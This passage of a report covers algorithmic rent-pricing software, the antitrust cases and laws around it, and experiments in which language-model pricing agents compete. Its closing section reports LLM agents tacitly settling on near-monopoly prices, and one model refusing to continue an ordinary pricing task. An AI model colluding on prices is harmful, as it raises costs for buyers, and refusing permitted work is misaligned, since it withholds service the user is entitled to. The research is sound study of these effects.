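If the landlord thinks both situations are equally likely, it expects an average of $17,850 from charging $2,100, so it charges $2,000 instead. A program that uses data from the rivals' leases recommends $2,100 when the rivals are nearly full and $2,000 when they are not, so the rent is sometimes higher than before and never lower.

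The program would have the opposite effect on a landlord that was 90% sure its rivals were full. That landlord would charge $2,100 without any help, and the program would lower the rent whenever the landlord was wrong.

Now suppose the program maximises the combined revenue of all the landlords who use it, including the rivals. If the rivals have empty flats and this landlord charges $2,100, it loses three tenants, who rent from the rivals at $2,000 each. The landlord's $14,700 and the rivals' extra $6,000 come to $20,700, more than the $20,000 the landlord would earn by charging $2,000. This program therefore recommends $2,100 in both situations. It differs from the forecasting program only when there are plenty of empty flats, because full buildings can't take a rival's lost tenants. That may limit how much landlords can gain from coordination when occupancy is high.

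### Rents in a slump and a recovery

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tried to separate the two explanations. They had yearly rents and occupancy for more than 37,000 buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They used conference surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies had pricing software and when each began using it. By 2019 about a quarter of the buildings, containing a third of the flats, used the software.

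They first compared users with non-users in the same city and price range. In 2009, deep in the recession, users charged about 3.7% less and probably filled slightly more of their flats, although only one of the three statistical methods found a clear difference in occupancy. In 2015, well into the recovery, users charged 2.7% more and their occupancy was about 0.7 percentage points lower. The lower rents in 2009 are good evidence that the software helped landlords react to demand, because coordination alone would not have led them to charge less than non-users. The higher rents in 2015 could be explained by either reaction to demand or coordination.

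The second comparison was among users of the software. If the software only improves forecasts, its spread through a neighbourhood should move users' rents and occupancy in the same direction. If it coordinates users' pricing, rents should rise while occupancy falls. Calder-Wang and Kim found the second pattern. For each extra 10 percentage points of a neighbourhood's flats on YieldStar, rents in buildings using YieldStar were about 0.4% higher and occupancy was 0.4 percentage points lower. For LRO the figures were 0.7% and 0.6 points. For users of either program, the share of flats on the other made no detectable difference. Calder-Wang and Kim caution that the pattern could also arise if landlords' costs were higher where the software was common.

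### Own profit or joint profit

To deal with costs, they built a model of how tenants in ten cities choose a home. In the model, a building that raises its rent by 1% on its own loses about 3.3% of its tenants. If every building in the data raises its rent by 1%, the buildings together lose only about 1.3%, because some tenants who leave one building move to another. A program that maximised joint profit would take this into account and set higher rents.

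Outsiders cannot see a landlord's costs, so Calder-Wang and Kim inferred them from actual rents, first assuming that each landlord maximised its own profit and then that all landlords using the same program maximised their joint profit. Under the correct assumption, the inferred costs should be unrelated to things that affect only the landlord's markup, such as how many similar buildings compete with the landlord's.

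For 2009 to 2017, the test favoured joint profit maximisation among users of YieldStar and, separately, among users of LRO. There was no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. For 2018 and 2019, after RealPage had bought LRO, the test could not distinguish full coordination among all users from no coordination, though it favoured some partial coordination.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing added about $25 a month to each tenant's rent in 2019, or 1.4% of the average rent in the ten cities. Across 4.2 million flats, that is $105 million a month, or about $1.26 billion a year, although the study reports $1.5 billion. They consider the estimate a lower bound because landlords without the software would probably raise their rents too.

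The LRO result counts against the argument that shared private data caused the problem. If LRO already relied on rents that landlords typed in, its users' rents looked coordinated without a common pool of private leases. A shared pricing method may have been enough to produce that pattern. Calder-Wang and Kim, who had no access to the software, suggest several possible causes of high rents, including explicit instructions to maximise joint profit and an error in which the program treats each landlord as a monopolist and ignores how rivals will respond. That error would resemble the spurious collusion of badly designed learning programs.

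*Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), starts from the point that shared information can change prices without collusion. It develops a method to identify rents higher than better information can explain.

### The White House estimate

*The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), by President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, gives a larger figure of about $70 a month as the cost of coordination for each flat priced with the software. The council estimated that nearly one in four flats in apartment buildings used a RealPage program.

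The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) calculated what coordination between landlords would cost, but did not test whether they coordinated. It used an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's results, in which a building that raised its rent by 1% lost 4.79% of its tenants if it acted alone, while all buildings together lost 1.93% if they all did the same. The CEA's *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024) explains that it interpolated linearly between these two figures according to how many flats used the software.

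A rough calculation shows how this leads to a figure near $70. If 24% of flats use the software, the straight line gives a loss of about 4.1% of tenants. In the textbook formula, the most profitable markup as a share of the rent is then 1 divided by 4.1, or about 24%, up from about 21%. With unchanged costs, a $1,600 rent would rise by about $74.

Calder-Wang and Kim have since revised both figures that the council used. Their estimate of $25 a month is lower than the council's, partly because it treats users of YieldStar and LRO as separate groups. The estimate for 2019 would be $53 a month if all of them had coordinated fully, but the test did not support full coordination across the merged company, so the $25 figure is better supported.

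### The case that RealPage designed it

The complaint's strongest evidence is a set of rules that it calls guardrails, which overrode the programs' ordinary calculations:

- The programs never recommended a rent below the smoothed lowest rent among the comparison buildings.
- If a landlord seemed unlikely to fill its target number of flats, "revenue protection" reduced the target instead of cutting the rent to meet it.
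- Once a landlord had met its target for a floor plan, the programs recommended the highest rent among the comparison buildings. Before 2022 they had used 95% of the floor plan's own recent high.
- If the best rent for today would earn more than yesterday's, the programs recommended it. If it would earn less, they recommended the recent average.

Some of these rules could make sense for a landlord acting alone. A landlord might reasonably be cautious about cutting rents, because a rent that is too low can last for a year, while one that is too high for a day may only delay a letting. The lower limit is harder to justify this way, because a landlord with a shabby building may need to be the cheapest in the area. If every landlord accepted every recommendation, the limit would also stop the lowest floor-plan rent in the neighbourhood from falling, however many flats stood empty.

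RealPage's executives also described a collective benefit. One said there was "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in landlords competing in a way that held the industry back. He expected that, with enough users, landlords would "likely move in unison versus against each other". Sales talk can exaggerate what a program does, but this claim matches the complaint's account of how the programs followed other buildings' rents.

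Landlords also allegedly coordinated directly. At a RealPage user meeting in May 2021, representatives of fifteen landlords spent about a quarter of an hour telling each other their plans for renewal increases and discounts. Pricing managers at rival companies also exchanged figures by email. If such contacts were common before 2020 as well, Calder-Wang and Kim's test could have detected their effects as well as those of the software. Separate meetings for each program's users could even explain why the test found coordination among users of the same program but not between users of different programs.

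### The case that landlords bought a forecasting tool

However, each landlord had an ordinary reason to buy the software, because RealPage advertised that it would help a building outperform its market by 2% to 7%. Users also cut their rents faster than others in the recession. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) lists what one court called "imperfections" in the alleged conspiracy, including that landlords joined at different times, only partly delegated their pricing and had no means of enforcement. RealPage said its products worked basically as they had when the Justice Department reviewed them some years earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo’s RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case*.

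A supplier that recommends rents to many competing buildings could maximise their joint profit without the landlords speaking to each other, and a landlord could override some recommendations without undoing the whole effect. Three industry figures, including a former chief scientist at RealPage, therefore made too strong a claim when they wrote that a rental cartel "isn't even possible", as reported in The Real Deal's *Industry insiders rebut claims of RealPage rental cartel* (2023).

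### Were the higher rents emergent?

If the software was only a forecasting tool, higher rents across a neighbourhood could be an emergent outcome, because nobody would have designed them and each landlord would have had a good reason to use the program. To qualify, the higher rents would also have to depend on several landlords' programs following one another's increases, and not be a rise that one well-informed landlord could achieve alone.

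If the guardrails worked as the complaint describes, RealPage deliberately built programs that raised rents readily and resisted cuts, so the resulting rents fail the first test even if no landlord understood the rules. They probably pass the second, since users' rents rose with the share of local flats on the same program. It is doubtful that they pass the third, because under joint pricing a landlord could earn more by undercutting the recommendation. Following it makes sense only if the landlord expects others to do the same or doesn't know that a lower rent would earn more.

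There is stronger evidence that RealPage designed its software to favour rent increases than that landlords agreed among themselves to use it for that purpose. The design's effect on rents is less certain, because the $25 estimate does not separate the effect of the guardrails from those of shared data, a common pricing method or direct contact between landlords. The settlement may help to separate these effects. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires RealPage End Sharing Competitively Sensitive Information*, RealPage must train its models only on private data at least 12 months old and remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts. If those features kept rents up, users should cut rents more readily in the next local slump than they did under the old rules.

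## When the law treats algorithmic pricing as price-fixing

Under US antitrust law, a landlord may charge whatever tenants will pay but may not agree with a competing landlord on what to charge. Judges therefore ask whether landlords made such an agreement. Economists such as Calder-Wang and Kim have tried to measure whether users of the same software priced as if they were one company, and a court could accept their measurements and still find that nobody broke the law.

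### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", which the Supreme Court reads as a ban on unreasonable restraints. An agreement need not be written or even spoken. Lawyers call an unspoken agreement tacit, which is easy to confuse with the economists' term tacit collusion. A tacit agreement can be illegal because the sellers have in some way committed themselves to each other, while tacit collusion without that commitment is generally legal.

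Suppose both widget merchants charge $22, and each holds back from cutting its price only because it expects the other to retaliate. Courts call this conscious parallelism, and it does not violate Section 1. If the merchants had agreed on $22 over the telephone, they would have committed a crime. Matching prices alone can't show whether the merchants agreed, and they may have an innocent cause, such as a rise in the cost of widgets. Plaintiffs need further evidence, such as private messages, or a decision that made sense only for a seller who knew its rivals would do the same.

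Courts treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal in itself, or *per se*. Once a plaintiff proves the agreement, it makes no difference whether prices rose or whether the sellers meant well. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to show substantial harm to competition in a particular market. Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of $25 a month would be central evidence in a rule-of-reason case. In a *per se* case, it would matter mainly for calculating damages, which private plaintiffs can recover at triple the amount.

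In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, competitors coordinate through a common partner, such as a software supplier. The supplier is the hub and its contracts with the competitors are the spokes. To prove price-fixing, a plaintiff also has to show a rim, which is an agreement among the competitors themselves, though they need not have met. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), US antitrust agencies argued that a supplier can invite competitors to act together and they can accept by signing up for its software. Competitors can be liable even if the supplier's prices are optional. In 1960 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a California car dealers' association over a price list that no dealer had to follow, because the dealers had agreed to use it as a starting point.

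### Two hotel cases about the same software

Federal appeals courts have twice applied these rules to hotel-pricing software from Cendyn and reached opposite results. Both appeals were about whether a case could continue, so the judges assumed that the guests' factual claims were true.

In the first case, guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip alleged that the hotels gave Cendyn detailed private data and received recommended room prices at least daily, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion (FindLaw's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*). Cendyn advertised that users accepted 90% of its recommendations. But the guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's private data to advise another. The hotels also started using the software at different times over about ten years, beginning with Caesars in 2004, which makes a joint plan harder to infer.

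A lower court found too little evidence of an agreement among the hotels, and the guests dropped that claim on appeal. They argued instead that the hotels' separate contracts with Cendyn had together raised prices. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected this argument, comparing Cendyn to a market research firm. If several hotels learn from the same firm that gamblers like to sleep late, they may all start charging for a late check-out, but they still compete for customers.

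The comparison suits a program that forecasts demand for one hotel. It would be much less apt for a program that maximises its users' joint profit, since each hotel would be buying advice that sacrifices some of its own sales to help its rivals. In *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, the American Antitrust Institute objected that the ruling exempts shared pricing software from scrutiny even though experts agree that it can raise prices. That goes a little too far, because the judges noted that their analysis might change if a supplier shared hotels' confidential information, and they did not decide whether a firm may hand binding control of its prices to an outsider. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* reported.

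In the second case, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, guests sued six casino-hotels in Atlantic City. According to Martino, Weiss and colleagues, the guests alleged that the hotels shared current private prices and occupancy figures through Cendyn and followed its recommendations about 90% of the time. The Third Circuit revived the claim on 29 July 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) calls it the first federal appeals court to let a claim of algorithmic price-fixing go ahead. The judges accepted that hotels can have independent reasons for using such software, but faulted the lower court for not reading the allegations in light of the "complexity and novelty of dynamic pricing algorithms" (quoted in MLex, *Atlantic City hotel operators must face US antitrust case, appeals court rules*, 2026).

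The acceptance rate can't explain the different results, because it was about 90% in both complaints. The Atlantic City guests alleged that Cendyn pooled private data, and they kept their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other. Alston & Bird (2026) call the rulings a split between the two courts over nearly identical cases. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, describe only a potential conflict. This more cautious description is better because the Ninth Circuit never had to decide whether the Las Vegas hotels had a hub-and-spoke agreement.

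Two cases against Yardi, another supplier of rent-setting software, also depended on the use of private data. In December 2024 a federal judge in Seattle refused to dismiss a claim that landlords had knowingly exchanged confidential data through Yardi's program. At that stage he had to accept the renters' description of the program, and he treated the alleged arrangement as illegal *per se* even though landlords could reject the recommended rents. In October 2025, in a separate case, a California state court ruled for Yardi without a trial, after evidence about the program's code showed that it did not use other landlords' confidential data to recommend rents.

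### The federal case against RealPage

The Justice Department and a group of states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords as defendants in January 2025. The government relied mainly on the landlords' contracts with RealPage, not on a secret deal among landlords. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the government claimed that RealPage and the landlords had illegally agreed both to share sensitive data and to use software that aligned their pricing. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software.

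The department and RealPage filed a proposed settlement, known as a consent judgment, on 24 November 2025. Its main terms limit the data that the software may use and the way it treats rent cuts:

- When RealPage's software recommends a rent, it may generally use only public data and the building owner's own private data.
- RealPage may train its models on private data from other owners only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from a lease still in force. Data at least 16 months old automatically meet the second condition.
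- RealPage's existing models may learn how states differ, but not how cities or neighbourhoods do. Future models trained on private data may learn only nationwide patterns.
- The software must let recommended rents fall below its lower limit by the same percentage as they may rise above its upper limit. The landlord sets that percentage.
- Landlords must choose their own settings for accepting recommendations automatically, and RealPage may not reward them for accepting.

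If a building has less than two years of records and its owner has no comparable data, RealPage may use private data from another owner's building, but only one in a different metropolitan area. RealPage may not use the same outside data for competing owners in one area, since that could also align their rents.

The judgment lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four. A monitor will check RealPage's compliance for the first three years, and the department can extend the monitoring by up to 18 months. RealPage pays no fine, but it must help the government's case against the remaining landlords, including making at least 25 employees available for interviews. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

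Rival landlords can therefore keep using the same program. In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asked the U.S. Department of Justice how the terms would stop RealPage from "setting common pricing rules" for them. There is some reason to ask, because Calder-Wang and Kim found signs of coordination among users of LRO, the older RealPage program in which landlords entered rivals' rents themselves. But the department notes that the data entered into LRO sometimes included private information, so those results do not cleanly test what a shared program does with public data alone.

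### The renters, the states and the District of Columbia

Renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022, and a federal court in Tennessee combined their cases. In December 2023 the judge let the main claims continue under the rule of reason. He did not treat the alleged scheme as illegal *per se*, partly because the landlords had not handed RealPage full control of their rents.

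Most of the landlords later settled. On 15 October 2026 the court approved settlements that require them to pay nearly $360 million and change how they do business (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The money is for people who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated the extra rent at about $105 million a month in 2019. At that rate, the settlements equal less than three and a half months of extra rent, out of more than seven years. The comparison is rough, because not every landlord settled and nobody proved the estimate in court.

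The settling landlords deny wrongdoing. RealPage is not among the settling defendants listed on the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. That October the Tennessee judge also refused to let state attorneys general join talks on a possible settlement, according to Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks*. He said he would consider their objections to the settlement's terms.

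According to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*, the same court ruled in July 2026 that the renters' private settlements bar the attorneys general of the District of Columbia, Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington from pursuing claims on behalf of their residents. The attorneys general can still seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords.

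Nine other states are still pursuing the case they brought in North Carolina with the Justice Department. RealPage argued that its federal settlement left the states with nothing to sue over, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Around the start of October 2026, the court refused to end the case, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026). LivCor, one of the landlords, had settled with the states in June for $7 million and agreed to stop using other landlords' private data to set rents.

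The District of Columbia's separate case, in its own court, was due to go before a jury on 29 March 2027. The judge has since cancelled that date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. Two more landlords had settled with the District for $9.3 million in September 2026, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

By December 2026, no court had decided after a trial whether the landlords had agreed with each other, whether contributing private data to RealPage's program was illegal, or how much the program had added to rents. The federal settlement doesn't help renters prove any of this, because a consent judgment reached before trial is not evidence of liability in a private case.

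### New laws in California and New York

California passed two laws in October 2025 that took effect on 1 January 2026. One of them, Assembly Bill 325, covers any product, not only housing, and applies to pricing methods that two or more people use and that rely on competitors' data, whether private or public. It bans using or distributing such a method as part of a conspiracy, and pressuring someone to adopt the method's recommended price. The ban on pressure could apply to a supplier that pushes a customer to accept the method's recommended prices, even if no customers conspired.

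The law also makes it easier to begin a case under California's antitrust act. A complaint must still allege a plausible conspiracy, but it doesn't have to include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. Plaintiffs who can show little more than parallel prices and a shared software supplier may therefore get to see a program's code and the supplier's emails. The second law, Senate Bill 763, raised the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million per violation.

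New York went further, but only for housing. Its law, which took effect on 15 December 2025, forbids landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of a program that combines data from several owners. The ban applies even if the data is public, and the state doesn't have to prove that landlords met or exchanged messages. Multifamily Dive called it the first statewide ban of this kind. San Francisco had passed a narrower ban in 2024 that covered only programs using rivals' private data.

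RealPage sued New York in November 2025. It argued that the law violates the First Amendment by restricting lawful advice, according to Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025). In September 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan temporarily blocked part of the law. He found RealPage "marginally" likely to win its free-speech claim, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. New York has asked the court to reverse that decision, and RealPage opposes the request.

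Ordinary price-fixing law mostly avoids this problem because it punishes an agreement, whatever words the parties used to reach it. New York's rule doesn't require an agreement, so it is easier to enforce but also easier to challenge as a restriction on advice. A law limited to private data might be safer, because the state could defend it as a limit on exchanging business secrets.

### The European rule on concerted practices

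European Union law bans agreements between competitors and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation without reaching an agreement. A firm may still watch its rivals and adapt to what they do. A concerted practice requires some contact, direct or indirect, that reduces each firm's uncertainty about the others.

The EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to shared software in its 2016 *Eturas* judgment. About 30 Lithuanian travel agencies used the same online booking system. Its operator messaged them through the system to announce a 3% limit on discounts, then changed the software so that bigger discounts took extra steps. The agencies had not discussed the limit with each other.

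The court held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part, unless it had publicly distanced itself, reported the limit to the authorities or regularly given bigger discounts. Sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it. European law can therefore treat silence as acceptance in a way that a US court might not, though each firm must still have known about the common plan. A landlord would be in much the same position as the travel agencies if it learned from a supplier's sales pitch that all users would raise rents together, but not if it thought it was buying a private forecast.

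### Four cases

The table shows how US federal law and EU law treat four ways of using pricing programs, assuming the sellers had no other contact with each other.

| Case | US federal law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals share a program that pools their private data | Possibly illegal; courts have let such claims continue | Probably illegal if the rivals know about the pooling |
| Rivals share a program that uses only public data | Legal unless they agreed to use or follow it | Legal unless they knowingly joined a common plan |
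| Two separate programs learn to keep prices high | Legal | Probably legal |
| One program learns to respond to a rival's fixed rule | Legal | Probably legal |

Private data matter partly because sharing them makes an agreement easier to infer, since a seller usually has little reason to give its secrets to a rival's adviser unless it gets the rival's secrets in return. But a program can maximise its users' joint profit with public data too. Under *Gibson*, landlords who each bought such a program independently could legally charge the rents a cartel would charge. New York's law, if the courts let the state enforce it, would ban the program for housing. In California, a violation would still require a conspiracy or pressure on a user.

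Two Q-learning programs can learn to punish each other's price cuts without anyone inviting a competitor to join a plan. The legal analysis could change if a supplier trained two copies of one program against each other and sold them to competitors as a way to avoid price wars. The competitors would then share a supplier that had a plan, and what they knew about the plan would matter.

A prosecutor would find even less evidence of an agreement when a learner faces a fixed rule. The seller with the fixed rule has acted alone, and the learner's owner has only tried to earn as much as possible given the rival's prices. A separate ban on monopolisation applies to firms that act alone, but it normally requires one firm to dominate the market, and neither of two similar-sized sellers does.

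The law is thus most lenient when high prices are most clearly emergent. Topkins and his competitors committed a crime by planning their poster prices together. If two programs that learned separately arrived at prices just as high, buyers would have no claim against anyone.

### Should independent learners be liable?

Lawyers were arguing about tacit collusion long before pricing programs existed. In 1962 the legal scholar Donald Turner argued that a seller with few rivals can't avoid taking their reactions into account, so a court that told it to stop would be demanding irrational behavior and would end up regulating prices itself. Richard Posner, later a federal judge, replied in 1969 that sellers choose to keep prices high and would stop if the law punished them. US courts have mostly sided with Turner. In 1984 an appeals court threw out a government order against four makers of a petrol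 additive whose pricing practices had weakened competition. It did so because the companies had not agreed on those practices and each could have had its own business reasons for them.

Part of Turner's argument is weaker when programs set prices. The economist Joseph Harrington points out that nobody can inspect a manager's unspoken plan to retaliate, but investigators can read a program's code or test how it responds to a price cut, as Calvano and colleagues did. A court could then order a seller to replace the program without setting any prices. Liability would also give firms a reason to run such tests before using a program. At present, a firm whose program learns to avoid price wars keeps the extra profit and has no legal reason to find out how the program earned it.

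Deciding what the law should forbid is much harder. When a program cuts its price after a rival does, the cut may be retaliation or just competition for customers. A ban on quick responses to price cuts would protect high prices in many ordinary markets and miss high prices that don't depend on retaliation. Auditing each seller's regret avoids these problems by examining results, but it requires a lot of data and a reliable estimate of costs.

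Another objection is that liability could be unfair. A shop that buys a standard program and sets it to maximise profit hasn't done anything most people would call cheating, and it may be unable to tell whether the program has learned to collude. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, warned in a brief in the hotel litigation against exposing companies to liability for "rational and efficient economic behavior". The brief was about shared software, but the objection applies more strongly to a seller with its own program. The real-world evidence is also thin, since the German petrol study could not show that the programs had learned by themselves to keep margins high.

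These objections are strongest against prison sentences and triple damages, and weaker against an order to change a program, which would not require a court to find that its owner fixed prices. Britain's competition authority can already order such changes after investigating a market, even if no firm has broken the law, and Germany's has had a similar power since 2023. Either authority could use this power to test the pricing programs of neighbouring petrol stations and order changes if the programs kept prices high.

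## Language models as competing sellers

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to choose and carry out actions such as setting a price. The owner states the goal in ordinary English and leaves the method to the model. The agent has no equivalent of a Q-learning program's table of 3,375 numbers, from which an investigator could read the program's whole strategy. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) notes that the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic and the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted pricing tools built on generative AI.

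### From an instruction to a price

Fish and colleagues also ran the first experiments with competing sellers of this kind. In each round, their program sends the model a message with four parts:

1. The owner's instruction, which makes long-run profit the top priority.
2. The cost of one unit and a price above which nobody will buy.
3. All sellers' prices in the last 100 rounds, with the agent's own sales and profits.
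4. Notes that the model wrote in the previous round about its plans and what it has learned.

The model replies with its reasoning, new notes and a price. It has no memory of earlier rounds beyond what the message contains. When GPT-4 was the only seller in a market, it settled at the monopoly price in all 12 runs with its notes, but in only six of 12 when the researchers erased them every round.

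The agent needs no long training because its language model has already learned from huge amounts of text. When the researchers asked new agents whether pricing below a competitor usually sells more, all of them answered yes. In an earlier single-seller test, GPT-4 priced almost perfectly within 100 rounds, although nobody had told it how sales depended on price, whereas Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle. Of the five language models that the researchers tried around the start of 2024, only GPT-4 found the monopoly price. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, in one case because its advice might "take advantage of consumers".

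### Two instructions, two price levels

In the main experiment, two GPT-4 agents competed for 300 rounds in Calvano and colleagues' test market, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. They could not communicate, and neither was told that its rival was a program. The researchers compared two instructions, running each 21 times. One ended by telling the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other told it to explore and to keep in mind that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

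Both instructions led to prices above the competitive level. With the undercutting instruction, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, about halfway to the monopoly price. With the profitability instruction, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level. Neither instruction mentioned cooperation or retaliation. The agents already knew they could undercut, so the reminder probably worked by drawing their attention to that option.

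A third instruction said that early profit is always better than late profit, which should have made a price war less of a deterrent. The average price was again 1.69, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often as under the undercutting instruction. Fish and colleagues speculate that any mention of the future, even one that plays down its importance, leads the model to write more about it.

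Wording had a similar effect in auctions. Two agents bid for an item that both valued equally, so competition should have left them almost no profit. Their average profit was 0.6% of the item's value when they were reminded that higher bids win more often, and 11.5% when they were reminded that lower bids cost less.

The high prices come closer than the Q-learners' prices to passing all three tests for an emergent outcome. Nobody asked for them, and many shopkeepers would give an agent the goal of long-run profit. It is less certain whether one agent would produce such prices alone. An agent with the profitability instruction charged less when its rival had the undercutting instruction than when both had the profitability instruction, which suggests that the high prices depend on both sellers.

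### Price wars, planned and real

The agents' plans contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war, nearly always to say it should be avoided. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers reset finished runs to an early round and replaced the agent's plan with a warning about price wars. The agent's next price was 0.039 higher on average. When they inserted a plan to undercut instead, it was 0.038 lower. Both tests also erased the agent's other notes, but prices moved in opposite directions, so the content of the inserted sentence mattered.

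Concern about price wars therefore contributed to the high prices, though it is hard to tell how much. The effect of 0.039 is small next to the gap of 0.22 between 1.69 and the competitive price, but the test measured only one round, and the effect could build up over later rounds.

The agents' retaliation was mild. With the profitability instruction, if one agent cut its price by 10 cents, the other's price was about one cent lower in the next round. Even a permanent cut of 10 cents would eventually lower the rival's price by only about two cents. Two sellers who expected no stronger reaction would settle at about 1.56 in this market, well below the prices these agents charged. A large, sudden cut might have provoked a stronger reaction, as it did when Calvano and colleagues forced one on their Q-learners. But the ordinary reactions were too weak to make undercutting unprofitable, so the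 warnings in the agents' plans may have kept prices up more than any punishment did.

### Later models

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the profitability instruction. The average price was 1.79, still far above the competitive level. The collusion index was about 0.43, where 1 means monopoly profit. Two sellers charging a steady 1.79 would have scored about 0.89, so prices must have varied considerably between runs, rounds or sellers. GPT-4 had earned close to the monopoly profit with the same instruction, so the newer model was less successful at colluding.

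*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reran the original comparison with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. With the profitability instruction, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting instruction, the average price was slightly below the competitive level. The instruction's wording therefore affected prices with another company's model too, though the size of the price rise differed.

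### Do differences between sellers break collusion?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about what happens when agents differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* mostly paired copies of one DeepSeek reasoning model and changed one thing at a time. It gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and told impatient agents to care only about the current round (a discount factor of zero).

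| Two sellers | Average price | Rise above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | 0% |
| Both patient, only one sees the rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Both patient, one using a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |

The study concludes that differences in patience and data weaken collusion, but differences in model size do not. The larger model led and the smaller one followed, though they took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195.

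Lee put four sellers in the same kind of market and varied which company's model ran each seller. The models were the cheapest that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek offered, with reasoning set to the minimum. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times, with 200 rounds per run.

| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price |
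|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

The index for GPT is negative because its sellers' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers bought nothing, not because the sellers competed. Both sellers and buyers did worse than they would have under a cartel.

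Overall, the average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markets that paired Gemini with one other model tended to be more collusive than the average of the two models' own markets, while those that paired Claude with DeepSeek or GPT tended to be less collusive. Only the market with all four companies' models was clearly less collusive, and its buyers did almost as well as they would under competition.

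The apparent conflict comes largely from what each study compares. Lee compares a mixed market with the average of markets that each contain only one of its seller types. By that standard, a patient and an impatient seller should settle at about 1.64, halfway between 1.80 and 1.47, and they settled at 1.62. Impatience lowered the price, but the difference between the sellers had little or no further effect. The researchers ran no market in which both sellers lacked data on their rival's prices, so their results don't allow the same comparison for access to data. Both studies are consistent with the view that which agents are in a market matters more than whether they differ.

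### Five sellers still charge too much

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* also increased the number of patient agents from two to five, and reports that with five the price was only 3% above the competitive level. It measures every rise from 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, even though the competitive price falls as more sellers compete. The table shows the rises recalculated from the competitive price for each number of sellers, using the test market's demand formula.

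| Sellers | Price reached | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Rise, as reported | Rise, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 3% | 15% |

Three agents reached the monopoly price of 2.00 exactly, although models might also choose 2.00 because it is a round number. The five agents had not settled after 1,000 rounds, and 1.51 is only the lowest of their prices. Adding sellers beyond three weakened collusion, but five sellers were not enough to eliminate it.

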